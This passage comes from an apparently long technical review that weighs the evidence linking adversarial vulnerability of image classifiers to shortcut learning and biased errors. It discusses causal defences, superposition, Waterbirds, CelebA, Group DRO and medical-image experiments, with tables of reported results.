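- The picture and the perturbation together make up the attacked picture (X̃).

In this graph, style and label are independent until someone looks at the picture. A green tint, for example, could come from a frog or from green lighting. The lighting has nothing to do with the animal, but once we know that a picture is green, learning that the lighting was normal makes a frog more likely. Style therefore carries information about the label when the picture is known, and a network can learn to use it. Zhang and colleagues write the probability of a label as a sum over the possible styles s:

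P(Y | X) = Σ P(s | X) × P(Y | X, s)

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker changes the second factor, the association between style and label, rather than the style itself. Changing the style, for instance by giving a cat an elephant's skin, would alter the image far more than a small attack budget allows. A network that relies on that association fails when the attack produces a different one.

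Their defence trains a network so that this association is the same in attacked and ordinary pictures. It minimises:

attacked loss + γ × ordinary loss + λ × (attacked style loss + β × ordinary style loss)

The first two terms measure errors on attacked and ordinary pictures. The style losses measure the errors of an additional classifier that predicts the label from an estimate of the style. When γ and λ are both 0, the formula is the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The researchers also added style losses to TRADES, a variant that trains the network to give an attacked picture the same answer as the original.

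| Training method (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18, no attack | ResNet-18, projected gradient descent | Larger network, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% | 49.58% |
| The same with style losses | 80.42% | 54.44% | 51.56% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% | 52.46% |
| The same with style losses | 81.22% | 54.55% | 54.09% |

The style losses raised accuracy under attack by one to three points, but in one case accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by three points. These gains are weak evidence for the causal explanation. The researchers assumed the causal graph without testing it. They also had no labels for style, so they estimated it from directions in the network's internal representation that its main classifier does not use. Nobody checked whether those directions correspond to lighting, texture or anything else a person would call style. Extra training terms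 can help for other reasons, and these also reduced the usual loss of robustness late in training.

CausalAdv's graph also fits poorly with the shortcuts in the rest of the argument. In Waterbirds, water backgrounds and waterbirds are correlated across the training data, before conditioning on any particular image. CausalAdv's graph makes style and label independent before conditioning on the image, so its "spurious correlation" is of a different kind.

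In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) use another graph, in which style causes both the picture and the label. This allows for a link between dogs and grass, one of their examples. But they assume that style is non-robust and content is robust. A lawn, which is style, can fill half a photograph, and an attacker limited to tiny pixel changes cannot turn it into a beach. A dog's fur is content, but it includes fine detail that an attacker can alter.

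Their method reached 53.71% accuracy under projected gradient descent on handwritten digits, compared with 41.84% for the method they built on and 69.84% for adversarial training. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 14.06%, 3.98% and 41.87%, in the same order. Their method improved on the earlier one, but the results do not show that it did so by removing style.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states the general idea more cautiously, hypothesizing that attacks should be harder to find if a predictor approximates the true causal mechanism. It cites a defence that models how each class produces its images. The hypothesis is reasonable, but some adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds than ordinary networks do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness comes from ignoring spurious correlations.

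### Attacks that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. An ordinary attack that tries to get a picture of a dog classified as an aeroplane might make it slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. To avoid using real features like this, Nakkiran looked for changes that made one network misclassify the picture while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still classified it correctly.

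The new attacks fooled their target almost every time but rarely fooled a freshly trained network. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these attacks.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools its target | Fools a new network | After shifted-label training: correct label | After shifted-label training: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
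| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned the visible content but learned nothing useful from the perturbations. These attacks exploited peculiarities of a single network, which Nakkiran calls bugs.

Nakkiran also designed a task with no fragile patterns. Each picture was all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training pictures, including the mislabelled ones. It then misclassified almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust classifier, so the weakness came from memorising the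 wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had meant only that fixing the bugs would leave an important cause in place, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that the attacks from which a new network learned nothing also failed to fool one, which supports their explanation of why attacks transfer.

This is a fair reply, but it narrows the premise considerably. Nakkiran's attacks fooled their target about as often as ordinary ones within the same budget, so useful features can help an attacker with full access to a network but aren't necessary. They matter more to an attacker who has to develop the attack on a substitute network and hope that it transfers.

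Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can invent a function that gives the same values on all real pictures but different values on slightly changed ones. This function counts as useful and non-robust, so by this definition every dataset has non-robust features, and finding them reveals nothing about the data. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, raised a related problem by combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows such combinations but argue that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. They reason that an attack on such a combination would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the shifted labels would learn nothing that helped on normal pictures.

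### Features that depend on how the network learns

A pattern that helps a network predict labels may have little other use. Li and colleagues tested this with three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from pictures without labels. Depending on the method, the network learned to recognise different versions of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove noise. They trained networks with each method on datasets of robust or non-robust features, then added a simple classifier to see how much the networks had learned.

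Each score is a network's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the same method on normal pictures, so a score of 1 means no accuracy was lost. Across the three methods and ordinary labelled training, the lowest score on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest scores were 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features still scored 0.645 on Tiny-ImageNet with labelled training, so the drop was mainly in the other methods.

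Attacks followed a similar pattern. They transferred well between three different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained with different learning methods, even when they shared a design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a learning method, rather than "real features".

This conclusion depends on an unusual standard. The MIT definition of usefulness requires only a correlation with the label, and a network trained without labels is unlikely to keep a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting them. Engstrom and colleagues had already acknowledged that some networks might not learn the non-robust features in a dataset. "Shortcut" also means something different here. For Geirhos and colleagues, a shortcut fails on images from a different source, whereas the features in this study failed under a different training method.

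The results weaken the idea that non-robust features are a fixed part of the world that any good learner would find, like the ultraviolet light in Sang and colleagues' comparison. If that idea were right, the other methods should have learned more from these features.

### Vulnerability from the way networks store features

Several other explanations do not involve fragile patterns in the data. One is geometric. Pictures have so many pixels that most pictures may lie close to a boundary between classes, whichever classifier is used. Another is a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues described a task where one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number of examples needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input values. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* replies that geometry cannot be the full explanation, because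 adversarial training does produce fairly robust classifiers. The paper presents the need for more data as a consequence of its own theory, since a robust classifier has to do without some of the information in each picture.

A more recent explanation looks inside the network. A network represents a feature as a direction in the space of its internal values. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and activating one feature slightly activates others. Researchers call this overlap *superposition*. With vᵢ for the direction of feature i and aᵢ for its strength, the network reads feature j as:

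aⱼ + Σ aᵢ × (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all the other features

This sum, called interference, is usually small because few features are active at once. But suppose 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and an attacker activates each of them by 0.1. Each adds only 0.01 to the reading of feature j, but together they add 1, which may be as much as feature j itself would add.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied a toy network that squeezes 100 features into 20 values, an arrangement called superposition, and then reconstructs them. When they made the network store more features at once, it became easier to attack. When they trained it adversarially, it stored fewer. In a ResNet-18 they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because nobody has a way to change superposition directly in a realistic network. As an indirect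 measure of superposition, they trained a second network to separate the ResNet's internal values into features, and it worked better on more robust versions of the ResNet. They suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but their evidence from real images is too indirect to establish that.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise test. In its artificial task, every input value counts as evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. Nothing in the data is irrelevant or misleading. The researchers can also recalculate the right answer after an attack, so they know whether the attack fooled the network or changed the correct class.

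The network had to pass its information through a bottleneck with fewer values than there were classes. To push the answer from class j towards class k, the best small change is proportional to:

Wₑᵀ (wₖ − wⱼ)

Here Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses to read out the two classes. Projected gradient descent found attacks very close to this prediction, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. When the researchers widened the bottleneck to one value per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

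They also suggest that attacks may transfer because networks arrange their features in similar ways, and not only because of shared fragile patterns in the data. Networks trained on inputs with strong correlations arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks on one worked on another. With uncorrelated inputs, the arrangements varied and only 5% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from real pictures is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the two involved. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two values, but only 0.16 with ten values, as many as there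 are classes. They therefore say that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary.

Superposition and non-robust features may also work together. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, so it had fewer features to store and they overlapped less. The published settings imply an attack budget roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take, which makes this result less surprising. The network was also reconstructing its input, not classifying images. Still, the experiment shows how removing non-robust features could reduce superposition, so evidence for one explanation need not count against the other.

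### Non-robust does not mean spurious

The MIT researchers studied a simple mathematical case in which each class is a cloud of points with the same shape but a different centre. An example of this kind shows why a genuine feature can be non-robust. Suppose two independent measurements of the animal itself distinguish two species. The first averages 1 for one species and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

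The best classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives a score of:

first measurement + 40 × second measurement

This classifier is right about 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for one that uses only the first measurement. But an attacker who can change the input by up to 0.125 in ℓ2 norm can shift the score by 5, enough to reduce accuracy to 50%. An attack of the same size reduces the simpler classifier's accuracy only to about 81%. The second measurement predicts the species better than the first but is easier to attack. Removing it would make the classifier more robust but less accurate, and would not remove a shortcut, because the classifier does not use one.

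Real non-robust features could be like this measurement or like shortcuts such as a slight blueness from the sky. The relabelling experiment doesn't show which, because its test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, where shortcuts still work. The MIT researchers also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of pictures collected by other researchers, on which classifiers are generally less accurate. Accuracy was 44% for the shifted version and 55% for the random one. The features therefore still worked after a small change of source, which is slight evidence that they aren't shortcuts, but nobody tested them on pictures with different backgrounds or from very different cameras.

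The second premise is therefore only partly right. Common attacks alter faint patterns that help classifiers predict the label, and these patterns help explain why one attack can fool many networks. The evidence that the patterns are shortcuts is much weaker. Attacks can also exploit memorised errors, peculiarities of a single network and overlap between stored features. None of these experiments measures how much each cause contributes. The 43.7% accuracy in the relabelling experiment shows how useful the faint patterns are, but it does not measure what share of attacks depend on them.

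## Do shortcuts cause biased errors?

The third premise is that biased errors come from relying on shortcuts. Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, where classifiers do worst on pictures whose shortcut points to the wrong label. This pattern does not prove the premise, because such pictures are also rare, and classifiers might do badly on them only because they have seen few examples. Experiments that change only the shortcut are more informative, and they support the premise for these datasets.

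### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting photographed birds onto pictures of land or water, matching the background to the type of bird 95% of the time. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs with labels for 40 attributes, and its link between gender and hair colour was not deliberately created. The Waterbirds counts below come from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), and the CelebA shares come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022).

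| Waterbirds group | Training pictures | CelebA group | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | Woman, not blond | 44% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | Man, not blond | 41% |
| Landbird on water | 184 (3.8%) | Woman, blond | 14% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 (1.2%) | Man, blond | 1% |

### Why average error favours the majority

In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-34 to recognise blond hair in CelebA. The model classified 92.1% of blond women correctly, but only 23.6% of blond men.

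As with waterbirds on land, this failure hardly affects average accuracy. Blond men are only 1% of the pictures, so raising their accuracy to 92.1% would raise overall accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. A 5-point drop in accuracy on blond women would cancel that gain.

Using gender also reduces average error when the hair colour is unclear. CelebA has about 3 women without blond hair for every blond woman, so "blond" is the better guess for a woman if hair like hers is more than about 3 times as common among blond people as among others. For men the ratio is 41 to 1. A classifier that minimises average error on pictures with CelebA's mix of people should therefore need about 13 times stronger evidence of blondness for a man than for a woman, which makes it misclassify more blond men.

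The 23.6% figure is unusually low. Yang and colleagues also report a worst-group accuracy of 49.9% (± 8.7 points) for ordinary ResNet-34s on this task, and Kirichenko and colleagues measured 46.9% with a ResNet-50. The gap varies considerably but is large in every case.

A network can also classify every training picture correctly and still have the bias. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a ResNet-18 on a small sample of CelebA in which blond men and non-blond women were each 1% of the pictures. It reached 100% accuracy on every group in the training set, but its worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 38.2%. It probably learned to predict hair colour from gender and memorised the few exceptions, which did not help it classify new pictures.

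### Changing the background

Kirichenko and colleagues made three versions of Waterbirds, in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, and trained a ResNet-50 on each. They trained a fourth on birds against plain grey, then tested all four on birds with ordinary backgrounds and on birds against grey.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
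|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

In the first three rows, worst-group accuracy on ordinary backgrounds falls by more than 50 points as the correlation strengthens, while accuracy on grey backgrounds hardly changes. The networks therefore learned to recognise the birds about equally well at each correlation strength, but made more errors because the background overrode what they had learned. This is strong evidence for the premise, since too little training on waterbirds or landbirds would have lowered accuracy on grey backgrounds too.

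The last row suggests that worst-group accuracy alone can be misleading. A network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned from Waterbirds to associate water with waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary backgrounds was 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained on the standard dataset. It was probably confused by scenery it had not learned to ignore, so the two networks probably have similar scores for different reasons.

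All four networks had also trained on ImageNet first, so they may have already learned useful bird features before training on Waterbirds. To test whether networks learn core features without pretraining, the researchers trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and an object that is harder to recognize, such as a coat or dress, in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group. But a simple classifier could still identify the clothing accurately from the networks' internal values. It was less accurate when the bottom half showed a car or truck and the digit always matched the label, so a network does not always learn the core feature well.

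### Three ways to counter a shortcut

*Group DRO*, which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, is a form of group-weighted training. DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of the average loss over all pictures, Group DRO minimises:

the largest value, over all groups g, of the average loss in group g

The algorithm gives each group a weight and raises the weight of any group whose loss is high. The 56 waterbirds on land can then influence training as much as thousands of landbirds on land. Because a large network could memorise those 56 pictures, Sagawa and colleagues also penalised large parameters and stopped training early.

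*Last-layer retraining* changes much less of the network. A classifier's final layer multiplies the features from earlier layers by weights and adds them up to score each class. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network as usual, discard this layer, and fit a new one to a small set of pictures with equal numbers from every group. They repeat the fitting ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights. In the balanced set, the background no longer predicts the label, so using it would do little to improve the new layer's accuracy.

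Kirichenko and colleagues give these results for both methods, with the average weighted by each group's share of the training pictures:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

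Worst-group accuracy rose by 16 to 42 points, so the gaps did not close only because the classifiers got worse on the majority. Average accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points, as expected if the shortcut had been helping with most of the images.

Both methods break the correlation but also give more weight to rare groups, so these results are not a pure test of the premise. *Background swapping* separates these two effects better. Roder and Schweighofer trained a small network to find the bird in each picture, using 287 pictures with the bird patches already marked. A second network filled the hole the bird left in the background. The researchers then pasted birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds while training the classifier. This adds no new birds, and landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by about three to one.

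They tested the method on the full Waterbirds dataset and on a version without the 240 exceptions. The background-swapping figures are for a variant that uses background labels.

| Method | Worst group, with exceptions | Worst group, without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | 93.8% | 92.2% |

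Group DRO and last-layer retraining need training images that are exceptions to the shortcut, and without them they did worse than ordinary training. Background swapping creates its own exceptions. Even with exceptions, group DRO did worse here than in the earlier table. One likely reason is that Roder and Schweighofer decided when to stop training based on overall accuracy, whereas other researchers usually choose the version of the model that does best on its worst group.

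Background swapping may look more effective on Waterbirds than it is, because the test pictures are also birds pasted onto backgrounds. Results were less consistent on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of dogs in different places. Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5% to 72.5% in one of its six tests but stayed at about 89% in another.

### Does the shortcut disappear from the network?

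A classifier can stop using a shortcut while its earlier layers still encode it. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, trained a network on CelebA with Group DRO and reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy. They then kept its earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on the original, unbalanced data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% they got by retraining the last layer of an ordinarily trained network in the same way.

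A separate classifier could also tell men from women with 92.5% accuracy using the Group DRO network's features. A training penalty that brought the features of men and women with the same hair colour closer together reduced this accuracy to 72.2% and raised worst-group accuracy with the new last layer to 64.1%. Group DRO had apparently done little to remove gender from the features, so the bias could return if a developer reused them for another classifier.

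Other attempts to stop networks using gender have worked on one task and failed on another. In *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) gave a network an artificial gender signal during training, a row of zeros for one gender and a row of ones for the other. They intended the network to use this signal instead of learning gender from the face. At test time, they set the signal to 0.5 for everyone, so it could no longer affect the genders differently.

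Their measure of gender bias fell from 40.8% to 10.1% for recognising blond hair, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 91.5%. For predicting whether labellers had called someone attractive, bias fell only from 26.2% to 24.1%. Switching the artificial signal changed the network's predicted probabilities by an average of 0.26 in the hair task but 0.01 in the attractiveness task. In the attractiveness task, the network did not rely on the signal and presumably still used the face, so that result does not show that gender was unimportant. The researchers then developed a version that makes the network rely more heavily on the signal.

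### With only eight exceptions

Most tests of these methods had at least dozens of exceptions to the shortcut, and often hundreds. Delzer and Bender repeated some of these tests under harder conditions. For CelebA hair colour, they used 800 pictures for training and 200 to choose between versions of each network (validation). Each rare group had 8 training and 2 validation pictures. One version of the dataset had two rare groups, blond men and non-blond women, while blond men were the only rare group in the other.

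| CelebA hair colour, worst-group accuracy | Two rare groups | One rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.2% | 40.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 35.8% | 41.8% |
| Group DRO | 39.4% | 43.0% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 52.1% | 67.9% |

The study confirms that ordinary training produces large gaps, but last-layer retraining and Group DRO hardly reduced them in this case. Earlier gains of around 40 points on CelebA depended on having more exceptions to the shortcut.

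Delzer and Bender also used the methods differently from the earlier studies, so their results do not refute the earlier ones. To start every method from the same biased network and the same data, they retrained the last layer on pictures the network had been trained on, although Kirichenko and colleagues recommend new ones. The network already classified all 32 of these pictures correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO after ordinary training, although developers normally use it from the start.

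The method in the last row did better by generating new training pictures. It alters each training picture until the biased network's prediction changes. A second model then checks whether the hair colour has changed. If it has not, the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. In this experiment, the second model was trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have, so the comparison favours this method. In practice, a human expert would check the pictures instead.

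Developers also need to know which group each picture belongs to. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering pictures by which parts had influenced the network. This worked well for an artificial dataset of coloured squares. On CelebA, it often sorted people by background colour instead of gender, and the researchers could not get usable labels. Background colour may have been another shortcut in their small sample.

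### Countering one shortcut can strengthen another

Real photographs often contain several shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study two at once. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" ones, such as trucks. Each car stands in front of an urban or country scene, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The scene and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently. Both match in 90.25% of the training pictures, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

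An ordinary ResNet-50 was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the same mix as the training set. The study measured how many percentage points it lost when the scene, the object or both were misleading, then applied Group DRO with labels for one shortcut or both.

| Training | Misleading scene | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO with scene labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
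| Group DRO with object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO with both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Countering the scene shortcut more than doubled the accuracy lost to a misleading object, and countering the object shortcut doubled the accuracy lost to a misleading scene. This makes sense if networks rely on whichever features are easy to learn and predictive. Once training gives equal weight to images with matching and mismatched scenes, the scene indicates the correct class only half the time, while the object still does so 95% of the time. Last-layer retraining had the same problem to a smaller degree.

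Even so, Group DRO with labels for only one shortcut reduced the loss on the hardest pictures, where both shortcuts were misleading, although the network had become more dependent on the other shortcut. Testing only the labeled shortcut would have shown an excellent result without revealing this new weakness.

Methods that infer the shortcut have a similar problem. "Just Train Twice" trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. On UrbanCars, networks learned the scene first and the object slightly later. When the first network trained for one pass through the data, a misleading scene lowered the second network's accuracy by 8.1 points and a misleading object lowered it by 13.3. When it trained for two passes, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points.

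Li and colleagues reduced all three losses to 5.9 points or less by training a separate last layer on each type of altered image, such as those with a swapped scene or object, and combining the layers' outputs. The method requires developers to know every shortcut in advance.

### When removing a shortcut raises error

Removing a spurious feature can also lower accuracy. One reason is that the core features may be unclear, as when a photograph is too blurred to show the hair. Another is that the removal may damage core features, for example if erasing a person also erases the barbell they are holding. A Stanford AI Lab blog post explains an argument by Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang that accuracy can fall even without these problems.

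Their argument uses a linear model with more features than training examples. The core features z determine the target y exactly, and they also determine the spurious feature s:

y = θ · z and s = β · z

The spurious feature therefore adds no information beyond the core features. But with so few examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares, as researchers believe gradient descent tends to do.

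Suppose there are three core features, with θ = (2, 2, 2) and β = (1, 2, −2). The only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), so y = 2 and s = 1. Without s, the model with the smallest weights puts a weight of 2 on the first feature and 0 on the others, so its squared weights sum to 4. With s available, the model can put a weight of 1 on the first feature and 1 on s, which lowers the sum to 2.

Because s is itself a mixture of the core features, the second model implicitly gives weights to features that never varied in training:

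| Core feature | True weight | Weight in the model without s | Effective weight in the model with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Removing s raises the error from 0 to 2 for each unit of the second feature, which the model with s happens to get right, and lowers it from 4 to 2 for each unit of the third. (The blog post states this the wrong way round.) If one group of people varies mainly in the second feature and another in the third, removing s harms the first group and helps the other.

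Balancing the data does not solve the problem. Khani and Liang proved that, even when the target and the spurious feature are independent in training, removing the feature can reduce error on one test set and increase it on another. They also proved that removing one of two spurious features makes the linear model more sensitive to the other, which is similar to the result on UrbanCars.

They tested the idea on CelebA with a small network that predicted whether someone was wearing lipstick. The network received the photograph and a value for whether the person wore earrings. Without that value, overall accuracy fell from 82% to 81%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both lipstick and earrings or neither, and rose for those who wore only one. For people with earrings but no lipstick, it rose substantially from 33%.

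This shows that removing a shortcut can affect groups differently, but the groups that lost accuracy had started above 85%, and the least accurate group improved. The earrings also remained available to the network in the photograph. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that removing shortcuts hurts disadvantaged groups, although the theory allows it.

### Bias with other causes

Some differences between groups would remain if a classifier used no shortcuts, for example because one group has too little data. Even when the backgrounds were plain grey, networks trained on the Waterbirds dataset did slightly worse on one type of bird than on average. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the unequal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds. More pictures of the rarer type would probably narrow the gap.

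The effects of scarcity and shortcuts are hard to separate completely, because a shortcut does the most harm when few training examples contradict it. On the full CelebA dataset, though, retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, so the networks had already learned the features needed to classify blond men's hair, despite the scarcity of examples.

Mistaken labels also affect small groups most. Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are inconsistent and sometimes wrong. Suppose labellers had marked 1% of non-blond men as blond. Those mistakes would be 0.4% of the dataset but about 40% of the pictures labelled as blond men, and a perfect classifier would score about 60% on that group. The real labelling error rate is probably much lower, since Group DRO reached 88.9%. Label errors may explain some of the remaining 11 points, but they can't explain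 most of the 42 points that Group DRO gained.

Finally, some pictures are harder to classify than others, even without a shortcut. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds pictures whose backgrounds did not predict the type of bird, replacing the test backgrounds with grey still raised worst-group accuracy from 91.9% to 94.7%. The background was not a shortcut here, so the 2.8-point gain probably came from making the birds easier to pick out than they were in a busy scene.

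### Medical images

Shortcuts in medical images can harm patients. Delzer and Bender tested networks on microscope images of tissue, some of it containing breast cancer that had spread. The images from one hospital were pinker and those from a second were more purple, probably because the hospitals prepared or photographed the tissue differently. They selected training images so that colour was strongly linked to cancer, then tested the networks on equal numbers of images from each combination of hospital and diagnosis.

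| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, colour matches diagnosis in 98% of images | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Tissue, colour misleading in one rare group | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

Both methods helped much more here than on hair colour, even though the rare groups in the tissue datasets again had only eight training images. But Group DRO still misclassified almost half of one group in the first row, and a test that did so would be of little use to a doctor.

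The follicle images are closer to ordinary medical data, because the researchers did not create or strengthen the correlation. The task is to tell whether a follicle, the structure that holds an egg, has started to grow. The correct sign is extra cells or layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Of 576 growing follicles, 117 were small, and of 931 that had not started growing, 155 were large. Countering the size shortcut helped, but about three in ten follicles in the worst group were still misclassified. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the shortcut, because small growing follicles may have only just started to grow and so be harder to recognise.

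Neither dataset tests whether networks use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut. Those features could be harder to deal with than the colour of a tissue sample. The colour has no medical link to cancer, but many diseases are more common at certain ages or in one sex. A network that ignored age might treat patients more equally but lose information that a doctor would use.

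## When one shortcut causes both failures

The fourth premise is that the features behind adversarial attacks are also the ones behind biased errors, so removing them would reduce both. Some definitions of a shortcut make the first half true automatically. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that, in terms of robustness, a shortcut is any feature that an attacker can easily disrupt. Under this definition, every shortcut makes a classifier easier to attack, but the lake behind a duck might not count as a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues' definition leaves open whether attackers can exploit a shortcut.

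### A worked example with two features

An invented example shows how the two failures relate. A classifier has to tell apart two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, using two numbers:

- The core feature, x₁, equals y for everyone.
- The shortcut, x₂, equals s × y for a majority and −s × y for a minority. The number s is the shortcut's scale.

The classifier calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers with the sign of the result. Multiplying that result by y gives the *margin*, which is positive when the answer is right. The smallest ℓ2 change that can alter the answer is the distance to the decision boundary:

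margin / √(w₁² + w₂²)

If s is 3 and both weights are 1, a majority example has a margin of 1 + 3 = 4 and a distance of 4/√2, or about 2.83. A minority example has a margin of 1 − 3 = −2, so the classifier gets it wrong. The table compares this classifier with three others, using weights chosen by hand.

| What the classifier uses | Weights | Majority distance | Minority distance |
|---|---|---|---|
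| Core feature only | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Core feature and a large shortcut, s = 3 | (1, 1) | 2.83 | Misclassified |
| Core feature and a faint shortcut, s = 0.1 | (1, 20) | 0.15 | Misclassified |
| Core feature and a faint feature that equals 0.1 × y for everyone | (1, 20) | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Suppose an attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The large shortcut makes the classifier misclassify the whole minority, but the attacker cannot fool it on the majority, which is further from the boundary than it would be without the shortcut. The faint shortcut causes the same bias and also lets the attacker fool the classifier on the majority. The faint feature that holds for everyone makes the classifier just as easy to attack but causes no gap between groups.

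Bias depends on whether a feature's link with the label fails for some group, while fragility depends on how large the feature is relative to the attack budget. A shortcut causes both failures if that link fails for some group, the feature is small relative to the budget, and it has enough weight to determine the classifier's prediction.

### Why a classifier would use a faint shortcut

The core feature in this example is perfect, so a classifier does not need to give a faint shortcut a weight of 20. Real features are noisy, and a faint one can get a large weight if it varies very little, as in the earlier example of two species. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a model in which each feature varies randomly around an average that depends on the class. The most accurate linear classifier again weights each feature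 by its average divided by its variance, but multiplies the shortcut's weight by a factor τ, which is smaller when the shortcut is less reliable.

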